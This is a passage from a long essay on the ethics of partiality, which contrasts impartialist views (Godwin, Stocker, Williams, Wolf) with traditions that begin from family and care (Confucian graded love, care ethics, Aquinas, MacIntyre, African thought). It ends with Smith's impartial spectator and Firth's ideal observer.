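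Smith has done nothing wrong, and his visit did some good until he explained why he came. Stocker finds two connected faults in him. He is moved by the wrong sort of thing, and that thing lies outside the person he is visiting. If Smith came because you are easy to cheer up, he would have a better reason to visit a sadder and more easily amused patient in the next ward, so he treats you as replaceable. Stocker thinks the same is true of anyone who tries to live directly by the main modern theories of ethics. A man might value love very highly and value his wife as a source of it, but then he would have the same reason to value anyone else who supplied as much.

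Stocker admits that motives often don't matter. A nurse can feed a patient well whatever her motives, and someone who keeps a promise out of fear for his reputation has still kept it. But friendship and love partly consist of motives. So a person who believes that only the general good justifies his actions must either act for the general good and lose his friends, or act from affection and have motives that differ from what he thinks justifies his actions. Stocker calls this split "moral schizophrenia", and he thinks that harmony between motives and reasons is one mark of a good life.

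Railton's Juan lives with this split and seems to manage well. Stocker doubts that people can do this in love. He thinks that someone who believes his love needs a further justification can keep loving only through something like self-deception. That seems too strong. A woman may believe that running is worthwhile because it keeps her healthy, and never think about her health while she runs, without deceiving herself.

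Smith is also a poor test of impartiality, because he lacks warmth towards you as well as any special regard for you. A visitor who came because "one ought to visit one's friends" would be partial, and you would be almost as disappointed. Another visitor might be delighted to see you and remember your grandchildren's names, but be just as delighted to sit with the man in the next bed. Some nurses and chaplains are like this, and patients love them for it. You might be hurt if you had thought you were her closest friend, but she is not cold. Most of what is wrong with Smith comes from his acting only out of duty, and a person without favourites need not do that.

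Kantians reply that Smith could visit you in the hospital because he likes you rather than out of duty. In "The Alleged Moral Repugnance of Acting from Duty" (1984), Marcia Baron, like Herman, defended a sense of duty that mostly works in the background. It would keep Smith at home if his own child needed him there, and would still bring him to the hospital in the tenth week, when he was tired of visiting.

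Stocker half agrees. In a note, he says that members of a happy family help each other without thinking about duty, but that duty matters when their affection weakens, because it secures a minimum of what love would normally provide. He adds that, roughly, the more often someone acts towards a relative from duty instead of love, the less love there is. This is unfair to some people, such as a daughter who has nursed a father with dementia for three years and may get up at four in the morning mainly because she has to. She doesn't necessarily love him less than her brother does, who rings when he feels like it.

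Stocker's example therefore concerns only one way of being morally better, which is having better motives and a better character. It gives no reason to think that Smith acts wrongly or does less good. He may do more good than your friends if he keeps visiting after they have stopped.

### One thought too many

The legal philosopher Charles Fried imagined a man who can save one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. Fried thought it absurd to make him toss a coin. As Callcut explains, Fried suggested that when impartial considerations don't favour either person, the man may use the chance fact of his marriage to decide. This is no more unfair than a lottery, since the stranger's husband could as easily have been the one in a position to choose.

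Bernard Williams discussed the case in "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976). He did not object to the husband saving his wife, but to the idea that the husband needs a moral principle telling him that saving his wife is at least permissible in situations like this. A husband who relies on such a principle, Williams wrote, has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that his whole motive would be that she was his wife.

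Godwin thought it wrong to save one's wife instead of Fénelon. In Fried's case, the wife and the stranger are in equal danger, so even a strict impartialist can approve of the husband saving his wife. Williams's remark is therefore about the husband rather than his action, and people have understood it in at least three ways.

The mildest reading of the remark is that the husband shouldn't stop to think about morality while his wife is drowning. Futility Closet's *The Drowning Wife* (2019) explains it this way, and almost everyone can accept that claim. Hare and Railton both thought that good people often do better when they don't calculate. On this reading, the husband's mistake is using a poor method of deciding, and the main problem with the method is that people can drown while he deliberates.

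Troy Jollimore thinks the husband should do more than act quickly. In a passage that Futility Closet quotes, he argues that the husband should find his wife's danger so important that it "drives everything else from his mind". Raja Halwani thinks this sounds terrible. In his view, the husband should act because his wife is drowning, but this thought should not shut out all others. Halwani is surely right, because if the husband could reach his wife only by knocking a child off the jetty, he ought to notice the child.

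On a stronger reading, the husband should never need a justification, even afterwards. He might dive in at once, but only because he settled years ago that impartial principles allow it. If he had read Godwin the night before and been convinced, he would have stayed on deck to think. His wife could reasonably mind that, even though he dived at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Williams as holding that even to consider sacrificing one's wife to impersonal justice is a kind of moral error.

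This reading is a real criticism of the character of fundamental impartialists, but it does not apply to Herman's kind of Kantian, who refuses only to do wrong for the people he loves. The husband's wife can hardly complain that he would not drown a child to save her. Being able to justify saving her is also different from needing a justification. If the stranger's parents ask the husband why he let their son drown, "she was my wife" will probably satisfy them. If it doesn't, he can add, without insulting her, that anyone may save his own wife first.

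On the most radical reading of Williams, the husband's choice to save his wife has no justification. Williams suggested that some situations lie beyond justification, and that deep attachments sometimes lead people to act in ways that conflict with the impartial view. Callcut thinks Williams was mainly concerned with a tension between the ideals of love and those of morality. If Callcut is right, the husband has done nothing he should be ashamed of, but he cannot claim that his choice was morally justified. Partialists make the stronger claim that saving her is morally good.

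This idea is also hard to limit. In *Against Fairness*, Asma (2012) recalls telling an ethics panel that he would strangle everyone in the room if it prolonged his son's life. He was laughing when he said it, but on the walk home he realized that he meant it, and he writes that he would press a button that killed a million strangers to save the boy. If love means that a husband needs no justification for diving in to save his wife, we need to know why a father would need one for pressing the button. The obvious answer is that the strangers have a right not to be killed, and the father ought to have that thought.

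### Two kinds of saint

In *Moral Saints*, Wolf (1982) considers a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. Wolf doesn't know whether such people exist, but if they do, she is glad that neither she nor those she cares about most are among them.

Wolf describes two kinds of moral saint. The Loving Saint is happy when other people are happy, and gladly gives up everything else. The Rational Saint wants much the same things as the rest of us, but pays little attention to his own happiness because he thinks morality matters more, and he feels the loss. If taking the stranger is morally best in the original hospital case, we could expect both saints to do it. The Loving Saint would do it cheerfully, while the Rational Saint would think about his sister all the way. Fu Tun, the Mohist who put his own son to death, was more like the Rational Saint.

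Susan Wolf's "Moral Saints" describes a Loving Saint, who acts from love of others, and a Rational Saint, who acts from duty. The two would be hard to tell apart in company. Both would be patient, even-tempered and slow to think badly of anyone. They would also take care not to favour people for qualities they could not help having, so presumably neither would favour a sister for being their sister.

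Wolf thinks both kinds of saint would have to give up a great deal. Some reasons are practical, since someone who spends all his time raising money for Oxfam has none left for Victorian novels, the oboe or his backhand. Other interests conflict with sainthood itself. A sarcastic wit depends on a certain resignation about people's faults, whereas a saint has to look for the best in them, so he may not be able to laugh at a Marx Brothers film in good conscience. He can't take up gourmet cooking either, because nobody could justify using resources for an elaborate duck pâté when they could help people in need. Wolf worries that a person this nice would end up dull or humourless.

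A would-be Olympic swimmer also gives up a lot, but she does so by choosing to follow her strongest desire. Wolf thinks that someone who wants to be as good as possible treats that desire as having authority over all their other desires. When the Loving Saint gives up his fishing trip without regret, we wonder whether he ever really loved fishing. The Rational Saint does love fishing but never lets himself do it, which makes Wolf suspect a fear of damnation or some kind of self-hatred. She finds it disturbing that the Loving Saint seems to lack a personal self and that the Rational Saint seems to deny his.

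Wolf points out that saints lack some good qualities that we are right to admire in Groucho Marx or a great chef. She agrees that some of our dislike of saints comes from discomfort about our own selfishness, and that this discomfort is no argument against them.

Wolf doesn't think the standard moral theories escape the problem. A utilitarian would not want everyone to be a saint, because such a world would probably be less happy. But an individual utilitarian deciding how to live would find her own lost pleasures tiny compared with the good she could do for the sick and the starving. She could allow herself a few hobbies to keep her going, provided she was ready to drop them. She would then value her roses for contributing to general happiness, whereas other gardeners value them for their beauty.

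Wolf finds Kant's ethics harder to classify. If it is mainly a limited set of rules about what not to do, a person could obey it perfectly and still have a life of her own. But then someone who did far more for others than the rules required would be no better morally than someone who merely kept them, which Wolf finds perverse. She thinks Katharine Hepburn or Jane Austen is as good a role model as Mother Teresa, but that it would be absurd to deny that Mother Teresa is morally better.

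Wolf accepts that the saint is more moral but denies that this makes the saint a better person to be. In her words, "a person may be perfectly wonderful without being perfectly moral." A saint could still be morally better in all four senses, having the best motives, judging most reliably, doing the right thing every time and producing the best results. Wolf compares people from what she calls the point of view of individual perfection, which concerns what kinds of lives are good and what kinds of people it would be good to be. From that point of view, moral goodness is one good quality among several.

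Partialists can make only limited use of Wolf's argument, because most of what her saint gives up is wit and hobbies, and someone with no favourites could keep all of it. A man who treats nobody specially but plays the oboe every evening and does nothing for Oxfam is impartial in Gert's sense, and he is nothing like a saint. Wolf's argument applies to people who spend all their time on impartial beneficence, but it would apply equally to a mother who spent all of hers on her duties to her children.

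### Saints who take naps

Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replies that real saints, such as Francis of Assisi and Gandhi, were not like this. Francis was more eccentric than bland, and many saints have offended people by being truthful rather than nice. Saints tend to have an unusual capacity for joy, and people have left everything to follow them.

Adams thinks that Wolf went wrong by running together three descriptions of a saint:

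- someone whose every action is as morally good as possible
- someone who is as morally worthy as a person can be
- someone whose life is dominated by a commitment to other people's welfare

A woman who takes a half-hour nap fails the first test, because she could have spent the time on something more praiseworthy, but we wouldn't normally call her a morally worse person for it. Albert Schweitzer kept a piano at his mission in Africa and played it before he knew that this would help him raise money. Adams thinks Schweitzer could probably have spent the time on something morally worthier, and that this has no bearing on whether he was a saint.

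Adams thinks saints can have interests outside morality because sainthood is essentially religious. Wolf's saint has limited resources to meet unlimited needs, so he can never rest. Real saints believe that God's goodness is more than enough for every need, and that their own goodness comes from it. God can care about music and painting as well as morality, so Adams sees no reason why Bach could not have been a saint. He still agrees with Wolf that morality, understood as concern for other people's good, is too narrow to deserve anyone's total devotion. He thinks people who devote themselves totally to morality are making a religion of it.

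Atheists cannot use all of this reply, but they can use the point about the nap, which concerns character and shows that the most moral person need not make the most of every moment. This makes the impartialist ideal more attractive, but it helps impartialists only if they stop requiring the best possible act every time. Act consequentialists do require it, so they would have to say that Schweitzer did wrong by playing the piano but was no worse a man for it, much as Parfit said about Clare.

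Carbonell (2009), in *What Moral Saints Look Like*, also thinks Wolf's picture is too bleak, and supports this with the example of a living person she considers a moral saint. Psychologists have since studied larger groups of unusually altruistic people.

### Loving some people more

Wolf also considered counting qualities like creativity and style as moral ones, which would make her saint less moral than more interesting people. She rejected this, partly because we hope that people don't pursue such qualities for moral reasons.

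Friendship is a better candidate for a moral good that a person without favourites lacks. In *Friendship, Altruism and Morality* (1980), Lawrence Blum argued that caring about a friend for the friend's own sake is morally good in itself, even when it is not a duty. He thought morality demands impartiality mainly in certain roles and situations, such as a judge's, and that a person helping a friend is usually not in one. If Blum is right, someone with no friends may lack a moral good, and Wolf was too quick to call the saint morally better.

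According to the review of *The Variety of Values* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wolf defines love in her later essays as "caring, deeply and personally, for a person for her own sake", and treats it as a source of values that compete with moral ones. Times Higher Education's review of the book reports her view that we have to do something for the world, but not everything. So Wolf and Blum both want people to have friends, but they disagree about whether someone without any is missing something moral.

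People do seem to judge friendship differently from playing the oboe. They call a man good for nursing a sick friend for a month, but not for practising his scales, which supports Blum. However, they would call him good at least as readily for nursing a stranger, so perhaps they are praising his concern for another person rather than his partiality. An impartialist could then argue that an agent without favourites has the same good quality and extends it to more people.

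It may be impossible to love everyone as we love close friends and family. Gandhi wrote in his autobiography that a seeker of goodness must have no close friendships, because they bring loyalty and bias. George Orwell, whom Asma quotes, replied that "love means nothing if it does not mean loving some people more than others." Taken literally, this is too strong, since a mother of five may love all her children equally, but she can do that because there are only five of them. A hospital visitor can be kind to every patient on the ward, but loving someone as a close friend or a child takes years of attention to that person, and nobody has enough years for everyone. Sophie Grace Chappell, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly writes that an even-handed distribution of love "makes no sense and cannot be implemented".

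This doesn't mean that people have to choose between love and impartial concern. Asma mentions that the Buddha had a best friend, Ananda, and that Jesus has a favourite disciple in the gospels. He takes this as evidence that even saints cannot help having preferences, but it is at least as good evidence that someone can have favourites and still care about outcasts and strangers. Such a person seems to have a better character than either Gandhi's seeker, who has only impartial concern, or the father in Asma's button example, who would let his love override everything.

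Strict impartialists can also accept this if, like the later Godwin, they allow affection and ask only that people act impartially. The driver could probably take the stranger once or twice without loving her sister any less. But loving someone partly means being ready to act for them. If the driver left her sister behind on a hundred such evenings, the sister would have good reason to doubt that the driver loved her, whatever the driver felt.

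## Ethical traditions that begin with family and care

Stocker, Williams and Wolf wrote for readers who took morality to be largely impartial, and they asked how much room it left for love. Confucians and care ethicists start instead with people who already love their parents or look after their children, and ask how such people come to care about anyone else. Some Christian, communitarian and African philosophers give ties to particular people a similar importance. Depending on the tradition, somebody without such ties would lack a virtue, would never have grown up morally, or could hardly exist at all.

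### Graded love

Confucians teach that people should care for everyone, but more for their parents and siblings than for strangers. Scholars call this graded love. Its centre is filial piety, the devotion that children owe their parents. The *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his followers, calls filial piety and brotherly love the root of humanity. Huang (2017), in *Why an Upright Son Does Not Disclose His Father Stealing a Sheep*, prefers a later reading, in which the practice of humanity begins with them. On this reading, someone could begin with her parents and end up caring equally about everybody.

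Mencius, who lived from about 380 to 300 BCE, held that a good person cherishes things without treating them with humanity, and treats people with humanity "but not like parents" (*Mencius*, translated by Eno, 2016). For example, a son owes years of mourning to his own father but not to a stranger's father, however well he wishes the man.

These traditions treat concern for strangers as an extension of love for family. Mencius thought that every toddler loves his parents, and that people need only extend this love throughout the world. He told rulers to treat their own elderly relatives properly, and then do the same for other people's. King Xuan of Qi had once seen an ox being led to slaughter, whimpering like an innocent man going to execution, and had ordered a sheep killed in its place. Mencius told him that a man with enough kindness to spare an ox had enough for his subjects, and that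 saying he couldn't extend it to them was like claiming he could lift half a ton but not a feather.

This is good advice for a king, but the king's pity for the ox had no obvious connection to his family. Mencius also thought that anyone would be alarmed to see a baby crawling towards a well, whoever its parents were. His own examples suggest that people can feel for strangers directly, though the family may still be where most people get enough practice to do it reliably.

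Graded love allows exceptions to putting family first. Mencius praised Yu, the hero who drained the great flood, for working away from home for eight years and passing his own gate three times without going in. He also criticized holding to any fixed position without weighing the circumstances. A Confucian driver would presumably take her sister to hospital, unless the stranger's need were far greater.

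### Fatherless men and double roots

Mencius complained that the doctrines of Yang Zhu, who taught "each for himself", and Mozi, who taught universal love, filled the world. He said the first meant a world without rulers and the second a world without fathers. He called a person who acknowledged neither father nor ruler a beast.

Mencius's charge is unfair as an account of Mozi's teaching, since Mozi counted neglectful sons among the evils he wanted to cure. Wu, a scholar at Hunan University, describes how some intellectuals in Republican China answered Mencius by pointing to the Mohists' respect for filial piety, while others thought his criticism fitted Mozi's disciples but not Mozi. A better version of the charge is that a son who feeds his father well, but exactly as he would feed any hungry old man, isn't treating him as a father. That counts against a strict impartialist, but not against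 the later Mohists, who let people do more for their relatives.

Mencius also argued with the Mohist Yi Zhi, who held that people should love everyone without distinction but begin with their parents. Mencius asked whether Yi Zhi really believed that men can love their neighbours' children as much as their brothers' children. He had noticed that Yi Zhi gave his own parents lavish funerals, although Mohists preached frugal ones. Mencius said that Heaven gives each living thing one root, but that Yi Zhi's arguments needed two. Scholars commonly take him to mean that Yi Zhi got his principles from a doctrine and his motives from family feeling, so the two could conflict.

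Mencius illustrated the idea of a single root by describing how burial might have begun. People once left their dead parents in ditches. When they passed by some days later, they saw that foxes and flies had fed on the bodies, and they broke into a sweat. Mencius insisted that this sweat was not for show. They then went home for baskets and shovels to bury them.

The story explains well why people bury their parents, but less well why they should care less about strangers, since someone who came across a stranger's body in the ditch might sweat too. An impartialist can also accept that people first learn to love at home and ask why their love should stay strongest there, since how people learn to love need not determine whom they should love most. A Confucian would answer that parents matter for more than teaching their children to love, because a grown woman still loves her mother and owes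 her for years of care.

The argument for beginning with family is strongest as a claim about motives. Mencius thought a person who had never loved anyone in particular would have no love to extend to others. The lavish burials Yi Zhi gave his own parents suggest that even people who preach equal love don't manage to practice it.

### The stolen sheep

In *Analects* 13.18, the governor of She tells Confucius about a man in his village who was so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that in his own village, fathers do not disclose their sons' wrongdoing, sons do not disclose their fathers', and uprightness lies in that. Many translators write that father and son "conceal" each other's crimes or "cover up" for each other, which sounds more active than staying silent.

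In the early 2000s the philosopher Liu Qingping began to argue that this passage and two stories in the *Mencius* about the sage emperor Shun had been a source of corruption in China. In one story, a student asks what Shun would have done if his father had killed a man. Mencius answers that the minister of crime would have arrested the father, and that Shun could not have stopped him. But Shun would have thrown away the empire like a worn-out shoe, carried his father off in secret, and lived happily with him by the sea. In the other story, Shun makes his brother Xiang ruler of Youbi, although Xiang has done nothing to deserve it.

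Liu accepts some partiality. In *May We Harm Fellow Humans for the Sake of Kinship Love?* (2009), he imagines that his mother and a stranger are drowning and he can save only one. He thinks he may save his mother but may not push the stranger under to reach her. By the same reasoning, Liu could let the driver take her sister, because she doesn't harm the stranger. But the son who keeps quiet about the sheep his father stole protects a reputation his father doesn't deserve, and leaves the owner without help he could give. One defender of the son assumed that the owner was a rich landowner. Liu answers that the sheep might have been all a poor family had.

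Guo Qiyong and other defenders of Confucius argue that family love is the root from which wider concern grows. A tree can replace a lost branch but not a lost root, so they think people should protect family love when the two conflict. Critics reply, Huang reports, that a diseased root needs treatment too, for the family's sake as well as the neighbours'. Another defence is that no law or moral principle should demand what most people can't do, and most people can't testify against their parents. But if that were the full explanation, the man who did testify would deserve special praise for doing something so hard, and Confucius gives him none.

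Yang (2024), in *Reframing the issue in 13.18 of the analects of Confucius*, treats the passage as a sensible way for a state to balance the different social interests it wants to protect. Many modern courts likewise excuse a wife from testifying against her husband without condoning crime. This is a good reason not to force the son to testify against his father, but it leaves open whether he should do so voluntarily.

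Huang gives a more ambitious answer. He argues that for Confucius, being upright includes making other people upright, so the son has to get his father to mend his ways. Denouncing his father would damage the trust he needs to remonstrate with him in private, so he stays silent in public. Huang supports this with another saying attributed to Confucius, that a son who merely obeys his parents is not filial, and that a father whose child dares to remonstrate with him will not fall into improper conduct. On this reading the son is much easier to admire, because he wants the sheep returned. The argument works less well if the father won't listen, because the neighbour still doesn't get the sheep back.

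The stories about Shun are harder to defend in this way. In the first, Shun at least gives up the throne and does not order the minister to release his father. Bryan Van Norden, who defends Shun, thinks relatives may protect a murderer who is no longer a threat to anyone. Liu compares Shun with an official who embezzles public money to send his children to university abroad, regrets it, resigns and moves to America with his family. The official might well agree with Van Norden, but ordinary people would want him brought back. Liu also asks whether defenders would still admire Shun if his father had killed one of their own parents. The question is effective because the victim was presumably also somebody's father or son.

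Xiang's case is the worst of the three because Shun gives his brother an office meant to serve the people of Youbi. Liu accepts that a president may appoint a qualified brother. Stephen Angle, another defender, doubts that Shun harmed the people of Youbi merely by failing to put their interests first in everything. Liu replies that Xiang's wealth came from their labour, even if Shun limited what Xiang could do to them.

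Whether filial piety causes corruption is a separate, empirical question. In *Do filial values corrupt?*, Sarkissian surveys the research and finds no stable or direct relationship between the two. Other cultural traits predict corruption better, and China ranks very high in them. One is high "power distance", which roughly means that people accept large inequalities of power. These findings seriously weaken Liu's claim about Chinese society, but not his moral argument, because a son can wrong his neighbour by hiding a theft even if filial people are no more corrupt than anyone else.

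### A different voice

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg scored people's moral reasoning on a six-stage scale. At the lowest stage, children obey to avoid punishment. At the third, people try to maintain their relationships and be seen as good by those close to them. At the fourth, they uphold the law, and at the sixth, they reason from universal principles they could accept in anyone's position. On this scale, someone who settles moral questions by thinking about her family and friends is less mature than someone who reasons impartially.

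Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, challenged the scale in *In a Different Voice* (1982). Kohlberg had built it from a study of 84 boys, and women often scored at the third stage. Gilligan compared how two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy, responded to one of Kohlberg's standard cases, in which a man named Heinz cannot afford a drug that would save his wife's life and the druggist will not lower the price. Jake said that Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money, and compared the dilemma to a maths problem with humans. Amy thought Heinz should neither steal the drug nor let his wife die. She pointed out that if he went to prison, his wife might get sicker with nobody to look after her. She suggested that he talk it over with the druggist or borrow the money.

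Amy scored a full stage lower than Jake, but Gilligan thought the scoring failed to capture Amy's point. Jake was deciding which of two claims ranked higher, while Amy was looking for a way to preserve everyone's relationships, including the druggist's. This isn't a difference between impartial and partial judgement, because Amy doesn't favour anybody and it is Jake who would rob the druggist for the wife's sake.

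Readers often took Gilligan to say that women reason about care and men about justice. Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde combined many studies in 2000 and found only small differences, with women somewhat more inclined to care reasoning and men to justice reasoning. Most people seem to use both. But Gilligan's criticism of Kohlberg's scale doesn't depend on a large gap between the sexes. Kohlberg had to show that impartial reasoning is better, not just that some people reach it later. His best argument was that it can settle conflicts that loyalty can't, as when two friends want incompatible things. That doesn't show that someone who reasons well about such conflicts but doesn't know how to comfort a friend has reached the highest stage of moral development.

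### Caring for this person

Nel Noddings developed a full ethical theory of care in *Caring* (1984). She started from cases such as a mother who hears her baby cry at night and gets up. The mother attends closely to what the baby needs and, for the moment, puts her energy into the baby's purposes instead of her own. Noddings thought that caring is complete only when the other person responds to it, as when the baby settles or a pupil brightens. When someone is too tired or annoyed to care naturally, she can draw on her memories of caring and being cared for and make the effort. Noddings called this ethical caring. She thought it depended on natural caring, because a person who had never cared for anyone or received any care would have no such memories to draw on.

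Noddings distrusted principles that could override caring relationships. She found it monstrous that Abraham prepared to kill his son because God commanded it, though many believers find this admirable. She would presumably have judged Fu Tun the same way.

Virginia Held, in *The Ethics of Care* (2006), described a teacher with a rare gift for helping troubled children. He works out that he would do more good by staying late at school and leaving his wife and others to look after his own young child. Held argued that, from the perspective of care, he has reason to go home, because he and his child need to build trust in each other and nobody else can do that for him. An impartialist can count the child's need for a father as part of the total good. But Held would not settle the question by that total, while an impartialist would send him back to school if it still favoured the pupils.

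Held also argued that care is more basic than justice. Families have often managed with plenty of care and little justice, but without care no child would survive to have rights. This makes it nearly impossible for a person never to have had any ties, but it doesn't show that adults must go on having favourites. Ralph Nader, for example, had a caring family as a child but few close relationships afterwards.

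### Who does the caring

The sharpest objections to care ethics have come from other feminists. Catharine MacKinnon suggested that women value care because men have valued them for providing it. If that is right, philosophers who praise care may be praising women for putting up with an unfair arrangement. Claudia Card worried that an ethic of caring gives a woman too little reason to leave a man who abuses her. Held's example of the teacher raises a similar problem, since a woman has been looking after the child all along and he doesn't seem to consider her time in his calculation.

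Gilligan interviewed women who were deciding whether to have an abortion. She thought that some moved from looking after themselves to sacrificing themselves for others, and then to a more mature kind of care that included both their own needs and those of others. She therefore saw self-sacrifice as a stage to get past. Joan Tronto and Eva Kittay took a more political approach. Tronto asked how a society divides the work of care and who manages to avoid it, while Kittay argued that people who look after dependants have a claim to support from everyone else.

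These are good replies, but they require someone to ask whether each person is doing a fair share, which is an impartial question. Held included justice within a wider ethic of care. That seems wise, because a daughter who has nursed her father for three years may need fairness from her brother more than tenderness.

Card also complained that care ethics leaves out most of the people in the world. Noddings had written in 1984 that she had no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, because she couldn't complete the caring without abandoning people to whom she already had obligations. This is almost true by her definition of caring, since nobody can attend to a million children one at a time. But it is much too convenient as a limit on what people owe, because she can pay for hungry children's food without giving them her full attention or abandoning anyone.

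Noddings later gave more weight to what she called "caring about," which includes giving money and supporting just institutions. She thought it should help other people care for each other directly. Virginia Held extended care to citizens and foreigners through weaker relationships. Both changes bring care ethics closer to Mencius, who also wanted people to apply what they learn at home beyond the family. Care ethicists can then say that an agent without ties to particular people is deficient even if she gives generously, because only someone who knows a person well can meet some of that person's needs.

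### An order of charity

Jesus told his followers to love their neighbours as themselves, and Christian theologians have usually taken "neighbour" to mean every human being. Thomas Aquinas nevertheless argued in the thirteenth century that charity has an order, and that people should love some neighbours more than others. Oderberg (2021) defends a modern version of this view in *The Order of Charity*. He distinguishes benevolence, wanting someone's good, from beneficence, doing them good. People can want the same general good for every human being without exhausting themselves, but they can't do good to everyone.

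Oderberg supports the order with what he calls the argument from control:

1. Complete charity requires a readiness to act for someone's good, because wishes are cheap.
2. It is rational to be ready to act only so far as one has some realistic control over that person's good.
3. People generally have more control over the good of those who are closer to them.
4. Therefore charity should weaken as relationships become more remote.

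Like Jackson's argument about familiarity, this gives no reason to favor the sister when the driver can help both patients equally well. Oderberg says he means a deeper kind of control, which comes from emotional and psychological bonds. That control helps more in comforting a sister than in giving her a lift.

Oderberg has another argument that fits the case better. He thinks that family is a basic human good, and that a father who spends the evening with his children is living out that good rather than using them to produce it. The father couldn't do this nearly so well with the neighbour's children. Oderberg therefore answers Godwin's question about the magic in "my" by pointing to the next word. A mother who explains which child she picked up in the park by saying "But it's my son!" will stress "son". A kidnapper can also speak of "my" victim, but this gives him no reason to favour her.

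Oderberg ranks people in a rough order, from spouse, children and parents through siblings, other relatives and friends to neighbours, fellow citizens and everyone else. Severe need can change the order, and so can conduct, since a parent may disinherit a wasteful child in favour of a virtuous stranger. Roles also matter. Wolf had written that a concert ticket-taker might let in a friend without a ticket ahead of people who had queued all night in the rain, which Oderberg calls patently unfair. He is just as critical of her suggestion that a mother might protect her guilty son from the police even if an innocent man went to prison, and still deserve admiration. On his view, nobody may do wrong to benefit anyone else.

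He thinks that being a "global citizen" who spreads her charity evenly over the earth is incompatible with human nature. But he admires an aid worker who goes to Borneo to treat people she has never met, as long as she doesn't neglect her own family. She makes those patients her neighbours by going there. So a person who started with no ties could still practise charity, though she would soon have some.

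### Loyalty to a community

Alasdair MacIntyre argued that people need communities to be moral. In *After Virtue* (1981) he wrote that everyone faces life as somebody's child and a member of some city, trade or nation, and inherits debts and obligations from them. His lecture "Is Patriotism a Virtue?" (1984) sets out a case for loyalty. It holds that people learn morality in the form it takes in their own community, understand its point through the goods of that community's life, and need their neighbours to hold them to moral standards. Someone who cut herself off from every community would therefore risk losing all understanding of those standards.

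MacIntyre's argument explains why an agent without ties might be unstable, but it doesn't show that she should favour her own people. A woman who learned to read in a village school can read books from anywhere. MacIntyre could answer that she needs other readers around her to keep the skill. That is true, but they don't all have to be from her village.

MacIntyre accepted that if two communities need the same scarce resource to survive, a patriot may have to fight for his own, whatever an impartial judge would say. He thought that a patriot may criticize his government and even want its defeat, as Adam von Trott did when he joined the plot against Hitler for Germany's sake, but can't question the nation itself, regarded as a project. MacIntyre conceded that this exemption makes patriotism a permanent source of moral danger, but said that liberal morality is dangerous too, because people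 who hold every tie open to criticism may end up with no ties.

African philosophers have debated whether African moral traditions are partial. Kwasi Wiredu, from Ghana, thought that morality everywhere rests on what he called sympathetic impartiality, which means putting yourself in others' places and giving due concern to their interests. Kwame Gyekye quoted a maxim of the Akan, a people of Ghana and Ivory Coast, that humanity has no boundary. Motsamai Molefe, a South African philosopher, has argued that partiality describes African ethics better. He points to the high value people place on family, their veneration of their own ancestors, and the idea of personhood.

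Ifeanyi Menkiti popularized the view that a human being isn't born a person in the full moral sense. She becomes one over the years by taking part in her community and meeting her obligations there, and she can fail to do so. Molefe thinks this view favours partiality, because each of us is responsible above all for developing our own humanity, and we do it among particular people. If Menkiti is right, someone with no ties would be immature in a stronger sense than Kohlberg had in mind, because she would not yet be fully a person.

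Wiredu and Gyekye could accept some of that. A woman could become generous by looking after her cousins and then be generous to people from anywhere, as Gyekye's maxim recommends. Molefe's appeal to ancestors is harder to reconcile with impartiality, since people honour only their own dead. But honouring a grandfather takes little from anyone else and doesn't determine who should get the last seat in the car.

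## Whether an agent without attachments judges better

A father trying to find out which of two boys started a fight will probably judge better if neither is his son. But a father may also notice that his son is frightened when a stranger would see only a sulky boy. Philosophers can agree about both cases and still disagree about whether the best moral judge would have attachments. That question is partly separate from how people should act, since a woman could be a bad judge of whether her sister deserved a promotion and still be right to drive her to hospital.

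### Smith's spectator and Firth's observer

Wiredu's sympathetic impartiality resembles an idea of Adam Smith's. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith noted that a huge landscape seen from his desk seemed to fill no more than a small window. He thought that people's own concerns similarly look large to them and other people's look small. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that to correct for this we must view both sides "from the place and with the eyes of a third person" who has no connection with either.

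Adam Smith imagined a man who would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had killed everyone in China. Yet the same man would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those people to save his finger. Smith thought this was because the man carries an imagined judge inside him, the impartial spectator, who reminds him that he is only one person among many.

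This spectator imagines being in other people's places and approves of their feelings when he can share them. Smith also thought that onlookers would be shocked by a man who felt no more at his own son's death than at the death of somebody else's son. So the spectator can approve of people who have favourites, even though he has none among the people he judges. In the hospital case, he might well tell the driver to take her sister.

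Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, lists three complaints that critics have made about this figure. The spectator will share the biases of the society he comes from, there is no clear procedure for consulting him, and nobody can tell in advance whether his advice is justified. In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth described a more exact figure. On his theory, to call an act right is to say roughly that any ideal observer would react to it favourably. A summary from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, gives the observer six traits:

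- **Omniscience about non-moral facts.** The observer knows how much each patient would gain, and everything else about the case except which choice is right.
- **Omnipercipience.** The observer can imagine all of these facts vividly, including what each patient's pain feels like.
- **Disinterestedness.** The observer has no interest in anyone in particular. It can want sick people to get treatment, but not want this one to get it because she is a sister.
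- **Dispassionateness.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to mean that the observer cannot feel any emotions at all.
- **Consistency.** The observer reacts in the same way to cases of the same kind.
- **Normality in all other respects.** Otherwise, the observer is like an ordinary human being.

A partialist can welcome several of these traits. An omniscient observer would not overrate the sister's gain out of love, as the driver might. The driver would also go wrong if she could picture her sister's pain but not the stranger's. Disinterestedness, by contrast, removes the extra weight the driver gives her sister even after she has all the facts right, so only someone who already thinks that weight is an error will see removing it as a correction.

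### What a detached judge would care about

Richard Brandt doubted that a purely disinterested being would support any moral system. People have rules against lying and cruelty because lies and cruelty hurt them and those they care about, and a being with nothing at stake might not care whether anyone kept them. Firth has a partial answer, since his observer lacks only interests in particular people and could still want suffering to end wherever it occurs. It is harder to see how an observer with no emotions could react favourably to anything. M. C. Henberg similarly thought that most accounts of impartial procedures confuse impartiality with impersonality and so end up with indifference.

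C. D. Broad pointed out that trying to repair the theory by making the observer compassionate and wise can make it circular. If "wise" means "able to tell right from wrong", the theory reduces to the claim that an act is right if someone who is good at recognizing right acts would approve of it. That claim is true, but it does not help anyone decide which patient to drive. Firth avoided this circularity by giving his observer complete knowledge of non-moral facts only.

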